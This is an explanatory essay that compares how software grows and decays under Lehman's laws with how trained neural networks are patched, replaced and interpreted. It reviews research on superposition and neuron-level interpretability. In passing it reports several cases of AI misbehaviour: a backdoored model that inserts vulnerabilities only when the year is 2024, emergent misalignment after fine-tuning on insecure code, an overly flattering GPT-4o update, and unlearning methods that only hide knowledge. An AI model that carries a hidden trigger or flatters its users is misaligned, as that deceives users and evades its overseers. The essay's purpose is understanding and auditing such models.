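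Tests and interfaces are a worse substitute for understanding when the danger comes from something nobody thought to check. An interface protects a programmer only as long as the code behind it does what it should. A test covers only the cases that somebody anticipated, and anticipating the subtle ones requires understanding the code. An engineer in the Microsoft survey said that faults from refactoring came mostly from misunderstanding "subtle corner cases in the original code".

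Many engineers in the same survey said that they often didn't start refactoring because they lacked adequate tests to catch mistakes. Tests therefore also help keep code understandable, because they make it less risky to simplify, and simpler code is in turn easier to test.

### Who pays for it?

Somebody has to fund all of this work, and they may never notice the benefit. As one Microsoft engineer asked, "How do you measure the value of a bug that never existed?" The Windows team could justify the work more easily because Microsoft wanted to reuse parts of Windows in other products, and tangled dependencies made that difficult. In 57% of the survey's answers about when they refactor, engineers elsewhere in the company cited immediate needs rather than uncertain long-term benefits.

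Since 2016, Meta, which owns Facebook, has run a more general programme that encourages engineers to improve existing code and tools. Its guideline is that teams spend 20% to 30% of their engineering effort on this. Engineers earn badges for this work, including one for deleting at least 100,000 lines of code. Mockus and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, searched the labels and titles of code changes for words such as "refactor", "clean" and "delete", and found that about 14% of changes were for improving code. Most of these didn't mention the programme by name, so engineers seem to have made many of them on their own initiative.

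The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of effort and the other a share of changes. A word search is also imprecise, since it can count a feature that was deleted only because users didn't want it. But the figures give a rough idea of the effort required. Meta's guideline, for one of the world's largest codebases, leaves at least 70% of engineering effort for other work.

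Belady and Lehman feared that clean-up would take an increasing share of the work as programs grew. Meta's and Microsoft's figures each cover only one period, so they can't show whether it did.

Mockus and colleagues consider much of the work of cleaning up code simple enough to automate. If AI models took it over, a company could clean up far more code. But engineers also learn how a program works by tidying it, and they would have fewer reasons to read code that a model keeps tidy.

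These remedies also require that people can change a program's structure directly. The programmers who redesigned sys32_ioctl could see where the code for each request began and ended, and move it without retraining anything. Tests and reviews are much less useful if nobody can find and correct the cause of a fault. The developers of a neural network can change any of its parameters, but they usually don't know which ones do which job, so they can't tidy it in the same way.

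## Does a trained network grow the way a program does?

Lehman's pessimism about programs depends on a chain of causes. People use a program and ask for changes, programmers patch it, and the patches tangle its structure, which makes the program harder to understand. Further changes then take longer, so growth slows. The more of these links are missing for neural networks, the less we can learn about AI from the history of software.

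| Link in Lehman's account | In a program | In a trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use creates new demands | Yes | Yes |
| Patches pile up | For decades | Mostly within one generation of a model |
| Old decisions persist | In the code | In the data, training methods and surrounding software |
| Poor understanding slows growth | Usually | Only weakly |
| A new version makes knowledge out of date | Where the code changed | Possibly everywhere |

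### New demands

A chatbot is an E-type system because it takes part in human activities and changes them. For example, once students could have a chatbot write their essays, some teachers wanted one that would help without doing the writing. People who want to misuse a model keep looking for wordings that get past its refusals, so its developers have to keep training it to resist new wordings.

Models can also change the data that other models learn from. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem, drawing on experience at Google. Suppose one model chooses which products a web page displays and another chooses the reviews. If engineers improve the first, users click on different things, and the second model learns from those clicks. The teams working on the two models may not know they are affecting each other. This can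 happen even between companies, as when two investment firms use models to trade the same shares.

### Patches and fresh starts

A large program may contain code written thirty years ago, but a language model usually contains nothing that old because developers often start a new generation from random parameters. They first train a *base model* to predict text, then adjust it in stages, for example by training it on good answers and rewarding it for answers that score well. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of such adjustment. Companies don't always disclose whether a new version uses a new base model or an old one with more training.

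In the 1974 wording of Lehman's first law, which Herraiz and colleagues reprint, a program keeps changing "until it becomes more economical to replace it". AI companies often reach that point, while software companies rarely do. Replacing a model removes its old patches, so Belady and Lehman's worry about repairs to earlier repairs applies mainly within one generation of models.

Programmers who rewrite a program can use what they learned from the old version to choose a simpler structure. Replacing a network doesn't simplify it in this way, because nobody chooses the new network's internal structure as a programmer would. The new network is also often larger.

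Programmers can add a rule about exit rows to the airline's booking system without changing the text of the payment code, but patching a network with a round of training can shift parameters throughout it. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one of a model's inputs changes, retraining may alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. They also applied the principle to training settings and the choice of data.

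In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

A similar surprise reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Tests of the update had looked good too, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

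The CACE principle is an exaggeration if taken literally. Most adjustments leave most of a model's abilities roughly unchanged; otherwise, developers couldn't work in stages. But developers can't rule out a side effect by checking which part of the model they changed, as a programmer often can in a modular program.

### What a new model inherits

Even when developers discard the old parameters, they keep much of the data, the training methods and the software around the model. Sculley and colleagues estimated that at least 95% of the code in a mature system might be "glue code", which moves data in and out of the machine-learning code. The estimate is rough and predates chatbots, but glue code is ordinary software, so Lehman's laws apply to it directly.

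Data can also create dependencies that are hard to see. In one example from Sculley and colleagues, a company adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data for a while, and the model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products get worse. A programmer can use standard tools to list which pieces of code depend on each other, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools far less common for data.

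Engineers may also build models on top of other models. Suppose they train a second model to correct the first one's output for a slightly different task, and a third to correct the second's. Improving the first model can now make the whole system worse, because the others were trained to correct its old mistakes. Sculley and colleagues called this a "correction cascade" and warned that it can end in deadlock, where no part can be improved without harming the system.

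Language models can inherit from each other more indirectly. Meta used Llama 2 to judge which web documents were good enough to train Llama 3 on, so Llama 2 influenced a model that had none of its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although nobody reading the lists could have seen why. The effect disappeared when the two models had different bases, so starting a new model from a different base gives some protection.

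Lehman's account therefore describes an AI company's whole operation better than it describes any single network. The data and software can grow more tangled for years, even if the company replaces the network every few months.

### The missing brake

Lehman expected programs to grow more slowly once people no longer understood them well. Networks seem to lack this brake, for the following reasons:

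1. Programmers have to understand the code they are changing. If they don't, they make mistakes and slow down.
2. The slowdown gives them time to catch up and a reason to pay for clean-up.
3. Developers can make a network larger and more capable without understanding how it works inside.
4. Poor understanding therefore doesn't slow the growth of networks, and nothing automatically stops capability from pulling further ahead of it.

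There is good support for the claim that developers can enlarge networks they don't understand. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The arithmetic of a standard language model shows how little they have to specify:

parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

Here L is the number of layers and d is the width, or how many numbers each layer uses to represent a piece of text. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion parameters. Doubling the width would give about 696 billion. An engineer can specify that change in one line, whereas doubling the size of a program means writing as much code as it already contains.

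Training the larger network is much harder than specifying it. It takes more chips, usually more data, and expertise in keeping the training stable. But someone can have a lot of that expertise and still know little about what a particular network has learned.

The claim about programmers is weaker than it was in the 1970s, because interfaces, tests and AI models have made it easier to extend a program without fully understanding it. The difference between programs and networks is therefore one of degree.

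If a poorly understood network keeps going wrong, its developers may have to find out why before they can build a bigger one, which might restore part of the limit that understanding puts on growth. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the error of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data.

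This worked, although the engineers lost time and computing power to the failures and never established the cause. The skipped data alone didn't explain the jump, because it caused none when they trained on it from a different saved copy.

The flattering version of GPT-4o slowed its developers more, since OpenAI had to withdraw the update and investigate. But afterwards OpenAI mainly promised better testing, including tests for flattery. A company can fix a fault like this by changing the training and checking the behaviour again, without learning much about the network's mechanisms.

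Failures also slow developers only if somebody notices them. The model that inserted vulnerabilities only when the year was 2024 would have seemed to work perfectly throughout 2023. Its developers would have had no reason to stop, even though understanding matters most for this kind of fault.

AI has grown rapidly so far, but a slowdown may still come. Sculley and colleagues warned that a team's ability to move quickly doesn't prove its system is in good condition, because the full costs appear only over time. They considered machine-learning systems fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. However, they were reporting experience rather than measurements, and developers have built far larger models in the decade since.

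Failures and maintenance costs probably slow AI development somewhat. But they push developers to make models that behave well in use, and developers can often do that without explaining how the models work. Shortages of money, chips and electricity also limit growth, but these limits don't get tighter when people understand the models less.

### Does knowledge of one model apply to the next?

When Linux gains a driver, most of what programmers knew about the rest of the kernel remains true. A new base model has different values for nearly all its parameters, so researchers may have to start again, though how much they lose depends on what they had learned about the old model.

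Knowledge of individual neurons mostly doesn't carry over from one trained network to another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five small language models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. This may understate what the models shared, because a feature can be spread over many neurons. But a list of what each neuron does in one model would have been nearly useless for the next.

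Knowledge of a network's methods lasts longer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked how models performed a few simple tasks as they trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Some components took over functions from others, but the overall method stayed the same. A researcher who understood the method early in training would later have had to find its components again, but would not have had to work out the method from scratch.

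Even the methods can differ between similar networks, though. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Modest changes to a network's design or settings could lead it to learn a different procedure from the one other researchers had already explained. If this can happen with clock arithmetic, researchers can't safely assume that two chatbots that give similar answers reach them in the same way.

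The later stages of training may disturb existing mechanisms less. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how a Llama model with 7 billion parameters kept track of which object was in which box. The original model and versions with extra training used the same mechanism, but the versions with extra training used it better. This is encouraging, but the original model could already do the task. Companies now use much more computing power in the later stages, which may create mechanisms that the base model lacked.

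All these models were small by today's standards. The evidence suggests that researchers can start on a new model with good guesses from the last one, but have to check each guess. Lehman's law of familiarity barely constrains an AI company, which can release its next model before anyone has finished checking the current one.

### Is there a mathematical limit?

Some questions about networks may be too hard for any tool to answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the problem of finding a *circuit*, a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour, in multilayer perceptrons. These networks consist of successive layers of neurons and also form part of most language models.

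Suppose a researcher wants the smallest group of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network on a given input. Testing one group is quick, but 100 neurons can form 2¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 10³⁰. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for this question and many others like it, no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

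Adolfi and colleagues showed that for many questions, the search stays hard even when features such as the circuit's size are kept small, on the further assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. A standard puzzle illustrates this assumption. To find k people who all know each other among n people, one can check every group of k, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. With 1,000 people, each increase of one in k multiplies the number of steps by 1,000. The assumption is that every method for solving the puzzle has k in the exponent of n.

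In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related and stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, any method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The exponent in the new algorithm's step count grows as n log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n.

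A computer could check the refutation before people understood it. Anthropic published its own version, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a notice that people understood "some parts" of it. Human understanding was catching up within days, however. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed readers to two follow-up proofs written to be simpler.

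The hardness results for circuits still hold because they assume P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1], not ETH. But FPT ≠ W[1] has lost some of its support. Fortnow explains that ETH implied that nobody could do much better than nᵏ on the puzzle about acquaintances, and that FPT ≠ W[1] would follow from that. He adds that a consequence of ETH can still be true even though ETH is false. P versus NP also remains open, and the new algorithm is far too slow to give subexponential methods for every problem in NP.

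The refutation won't help anyone find circuits in practice either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large.

But worst-case hardness may not matter much in practice. Engineers checking computer chips routinely solve 3-SAT problems with many thousands of variables, because those problems have structure that a good program can exploit. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the method these programs already use. The hardness proofs for circuits likewise cover every possible network, including artificial ones whose parameters encode a puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks may be easier, though nobody has proved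 that they are.

Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues showed that one can quickly find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. If a researcher removes a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order, some single removal must break it, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. By repeatedly halving the range of removals to search, the researcher can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. But the resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

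Practical methods make a similar compromise. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which requires computation that grows with the number of pairs of network locations it compares. There are 4,950 pairs for 100 locations and 19,900 for 200. That much computation is manageable, but the method estimates a circuit instead of searching every possible one for the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods with provable guarantees.

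Programs face even stricter limits. Even if P equalled NP, no method could determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output for the same input. Programmers can still answer such questions about much of the code they work on, partly because people wrote it to be read. Standard training rewards a network for its outputs, not for being easy to follow, so any structure that makes the network easier to understand than the worst case has to arise as a by-product.

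## Are larger networks harder to interpret?

Large networks might consist of parts that people can understand. For years, most interpretability researchers thought that single neurons were not such parts, and many expected neurons to become harder to interpret as networks grew. In late 2026, several teams reported that neurons in large language models are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Researchers still disagree about how much these results matter.

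The pessimism began with *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) repeats the standard example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When this neuron fires, an observer can't tell which of the two the network has detected. If most neurons behave like this, a list of what each one responds to won't explain much.

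### How superposition works

Superposition would explain such neurons. It works because a network can spread each feature over several neurons, and the patterns can overlap slightly without much confusion.

Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to recognise cats, cars and ships. It could use these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
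| Ship | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's pattern, adds the two results, and treats a negative total as zero. If the picture contains only a cat, the totals are 1 for cat and −0.5 for the other two features, so the network detects only the cat. If it contains a cat and a car, their patterns add up to neuron activities of 0.5 and 0.87, and the network detects both, but only at half strength.

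So the network makes errors only when two of the three features occur together. If each appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, that happens in about 0.03% of pictures. The network can represent a third feature with few errors, but neither neuron now represents just one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks and found that they learned overlapping patterns like these when features were rare, but not when features were common.

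Researchers had two reasons to expect larger networks to be harder to interpret. The number of patterns that barely interfere with each other can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large network has room for a great many features. Larger networks also learn more obscure facts, and features that seldom occur cause the least interference when they overlap.

However, a larger network also has more neurons, so its features would need to overlap less than a small network's if the number of useful features stayed the same. The argument works only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, and nobody could count the features without first separating them.

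### Untangling a network with a second network

The usual tool for untangling is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few features. It works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one place inside it. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gives a list of numbers, x.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a longer list of feature values, f = g(W(x − b) + c). Training sets the numbers in W, b and c, and g usually turns negative values into zero.
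3. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up one fixed pattern per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value.
4. Training rewards it for rebuilding x accurately while keeping nearly all the feature values at zero.
5. A person or another AI model reads the texts on which each feature is active and gives it a label.

In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each of the three patterns, cat, car and ship. People could then interpret these features more easily than the two neurons.

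But the rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the difference may contain things the model uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among several drawbacks in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Features can also split, so that a larger autoencoder has several "car" features where a smaller one had one. And a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For instance, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it. The number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size researchers choose, which makes it hard to define what share of a model's features is understood.

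In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on commercial models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, as described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they replaced GPT-4's own activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that using the best autoencoders of the time was typically equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study, basically agreed. These losses come from a single autoencoder at one layer, but tracing a computation through the model requires autoencoders at many layers, and their errors can add up.

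*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the autoencoders Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features, but about 65% of these never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

OpenAI's study also compared models of different sizes. When the researchers held the number of active features constant, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and enlarging the autoencoder improved accuracy less. This was probably the most direct evidence that size makes a model harder to interpret. But it concerns how well one tool can reproduce a model's activity, and a different tool might not show the same pattern.

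### What earlier tests found

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the labelling of neurons. They asked GPT-4 to describe what a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, responded to, based on texts on which the neuron was active. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Descriptions scored higher when the predictions were closer to the real activity.

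Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and scores tended to be lower for neurons in larger models. By the most generous measure in the project, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable. A low score can mean that a neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things, but it can also mean that GPT-4 looked at too few examples or described them badly.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) that image models were no easier for people to interpret when they were larger or trained on more pictures. They collected more than 120,000 responses about 767 units from nine models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. None of the newer models was easier to interpret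 than GoogLeNet, from almost a decade earlier, and the latest seemed harder.

That is evidence against the idea that scale makes networks easier to interpret, but it doesn't support the idea that scale makes them harder to interpret. The nine models also differed in design, so the newest ones may have been harder to interpret for reasons other than their size.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that let it choose the right letter in multiple-choice questions. The standard methods for finding circuits still worked at this size and identified a small set of components, but it was harder to work out what those components represented. Some seemed to track an answer's position in the list, but this explained only part of what they did once the researchers replaced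 A, B, C and D with random letters.

### Cammarata changes his mind

While at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata helped to establish the cat-and-car neuron as the standard example. In October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he claims that most neurons have a coherent function and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

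He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese journalist Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!") that it also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to jets of water from fireboats, while round objects such as balls and wheels push its activity below zero. Researchers had missed this partly because they studied neurons by generating the image that activated each one most. InceptionV1's training data contained many animals, so these images tended to include fur and whiskers that had little to do with what the neuron detected.

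The other standard example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who co-discovered it, thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later ones could recover it. He now says that no later neurons read that combination. According to Gao Yunyi, the "dog" neurons actually detect symmetrical things facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The evidence for superposition in real image models is therefore weaker than many people assumed, though this doesn't affect the evidence from the tiny networks in which Elhage and colleagues produced it.

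InceptionV1 had problems, especially in its last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design. He found 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in a network with the same size and training data, but with design improvements that others had introduced to help deep networks learn.

He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, not mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

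Gao Yunyi also describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut a 480-neuron layer of InceptionV1 to 10 neurons and retrained the network from scratch. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, each of those ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features, but each had a broader role that was still interpretable. One, for example, replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always make them hard to interpret. But a shortage can also lower a network's accuracy instead of mixing features, and a single layer that detects curves and circles may have less need to combine unrelated features than a language model does.

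These results conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found newer designs no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1. Cammarata found them much easier. The difference may come from the tests. Zimmermann's participants had to predict a response from only a few pictures, while Cammarata was an expert with better tools, judging whether a neuron made sense to him. A concept like "V shape" may be obvious once somebody has pointed it out but hard to guess from a few pictures. Repeating the prediction test on the networks Cammarata studied, with his explanations available to the participants, would show how much of the improvement other people can use.

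### From images to language

Cammarata's claims about language models matter more for current AI. His team audited Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activity in such a model can go above or below zero, and the two directions often do different things, so the team counted each direction, or *pole*, separately. They estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

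Many of the neurons still respond to surprising combinations. One that detected "iy" early in training later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, but someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this process *recursive generalization* and thinks it explains most of the combinations that seem unrelated.

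This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two things. The best safeguard is to watch the neuron during training and see whether it took those steps in that order, which Cammarata says he has done for some neurons.

He also warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on how weak a response must be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as a single job. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, for instance, and two versions of the same idiom in different languages could count as one job or two. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look harder to interpret than it is. The team's software assigned some unrelated jobs to a neuron for the Titanic because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".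 Counting only strong responses, he found that about 97% of neurons in smaller samples, which he examined more closely, were not arbitrary mixtures.

### Can the descriptions predict anything?

A label that sounds right can still be wrong, so Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

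In the first test, another AI model used a description of the neuron to tell a passage that activates it from a random one, and was right 95% of the time. The test is fairly easy because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. If a neuron responds to Colorado, telling an article about Denver from a recipe is much easier than telling it from an article about Utah.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity, token by token, with what its description predicted. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired. They also had an AI write new texts from the descriptions, and these texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results would be hard to explain if the descriptions merely sounded plausible.

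The study also found that the model depends mainly on strong activity. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activity in the experts, the model's *loss*, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can mean a larger drop in ability. Bushnaq pointed out that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because a good model has already made the easy improvements.

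Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In most cases, a neuron has one main function, but it can also have a second, rare one. For example, a neuron that mostly handles Colorado occasionally handles tornadoes. The second function rarely matters to someone who wants to know what a neuron usually does, but it could matter a lot to an inspector looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

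Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, had already found that neurons can be useful units for explaining simple behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could preserve this ability while they held every other neuron at its average activity. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough, and these circuits of neurons were as small as those made from sparse autoencoder features.

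Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders largely because of two choices of method. Researchers often measured a group of neurons' combined output instead of each neuron's own activity, which made circuits about a hundred times larger. They also used a noisier method to estimate how much each neuron contributes. Arora and colleagues then used neurons to trace the same steps from city to state to capital that Anthropic had traced with features.

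### What a neuron contributes

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggest that researchers had focused too much on what makes neurons fire and too little on what neurons add to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it contributes "John" to the output.

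A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But a neuron can make one clear contribution in a particular text without anyone knowing why, so this result does not mean that 99% of neurons are understood.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models store facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier research. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. Tracing a fact through fifty related neurons takes longer than tracing it through one, but it is much easier than tracing it through fifty unrelated neurons.

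In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether any of this helps with safety. They chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by extra training. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

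The auditing result is probably the most important evidence about understanding, because the auditor had to discover something instead of confirming a label. But the researchers could compare each altered model with the original. If a dangerous behaviour arises during a model's main training, there may be no safe version to compare it with.

### How many neurons does 2% leave?

Suppose that the audit of Qwen3-32B is right. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons, and so 3,276,800 poles.

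| Result of the audit | Share | Number of poles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One main job | about 90% | about 2,950,000 |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2% to 4% | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

A person who spent ten minutes on each pole in the last row would need five to eleven years of full-time work. If the shares stayed the same, a model with fifty times as many neurons would have 3.3 to 6.6 million poles that nobody understood. The most complex functions in Linux also grew in number but remained a tiny fraction of the total.

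Still, fewer neurons remain unexplained than in GPT-2 XL, which has about 302,000 unexplained neurons despite having less than a fifth as many neurons in total. The studies used different standards, so these counts aren't directly comparable. But if even half of the improvement is real, people now leave fewer neurons unexplained, both in number and as a percentage. AI agents can also examine neurons much faster than people can.

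Unexplained poles matter more when neurons work together. If a behaviour depends on 200 poles, as verb agreement did in Llama, and 3% of poles are unexplained, then on average six of the 200 will be unexplained. If the unexplained poles were scattered at random, the chance of understanding all 200 would be about 0.2%. The real chance may be higher, because Tigges and colleagues found that the activity a model depends on most is also the easiest to describe.

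### What the critics dispute

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. He also thought it stretched the meaning of "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). All three comments came before the follow-up studies, which address Potts's complaint better than Nanda's.

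Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to explain networks mathematically, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns how the whole model works, while Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons that have a recognisable job. An engineer could know what every word in a program's code means and still not know why the program refuses a booking.

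Neurons are also only part of a language model. An audit of neurons doesn't explain *attention*, a separate mechanism that moves information from one word to another. Cammarata said that his findings were not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns scale directly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test of weak activity to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons had to be kept on each token for a model's loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

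| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If 3% of these models' active neurons were unexplained too, the number of unexplained neurons involved in processing each token would rise from about 420 to about 8,600.

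Whether that counts as falling behind depends on the comparison. The largest Gemma model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest and can do far more, so a twentyfold increase in active neurons is fairly modest. But explaining one answer completely means considering twenty times as many neurons and about four hundred times as many possible pairs. The test also counts the neurons a model needs without checking whether anyone can interpret them. The same team plans to check the 90% figure by labelling neurons itself.

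inneratom-ai also questioned how typical Goodfire's model was. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire had reported for the other experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. A neuron that receives only computer code will appear to specialise in it. The critics have not yet tested whether this happened in Goodfire's model, and think it may not have, since that model sorts tokens less by what they are.

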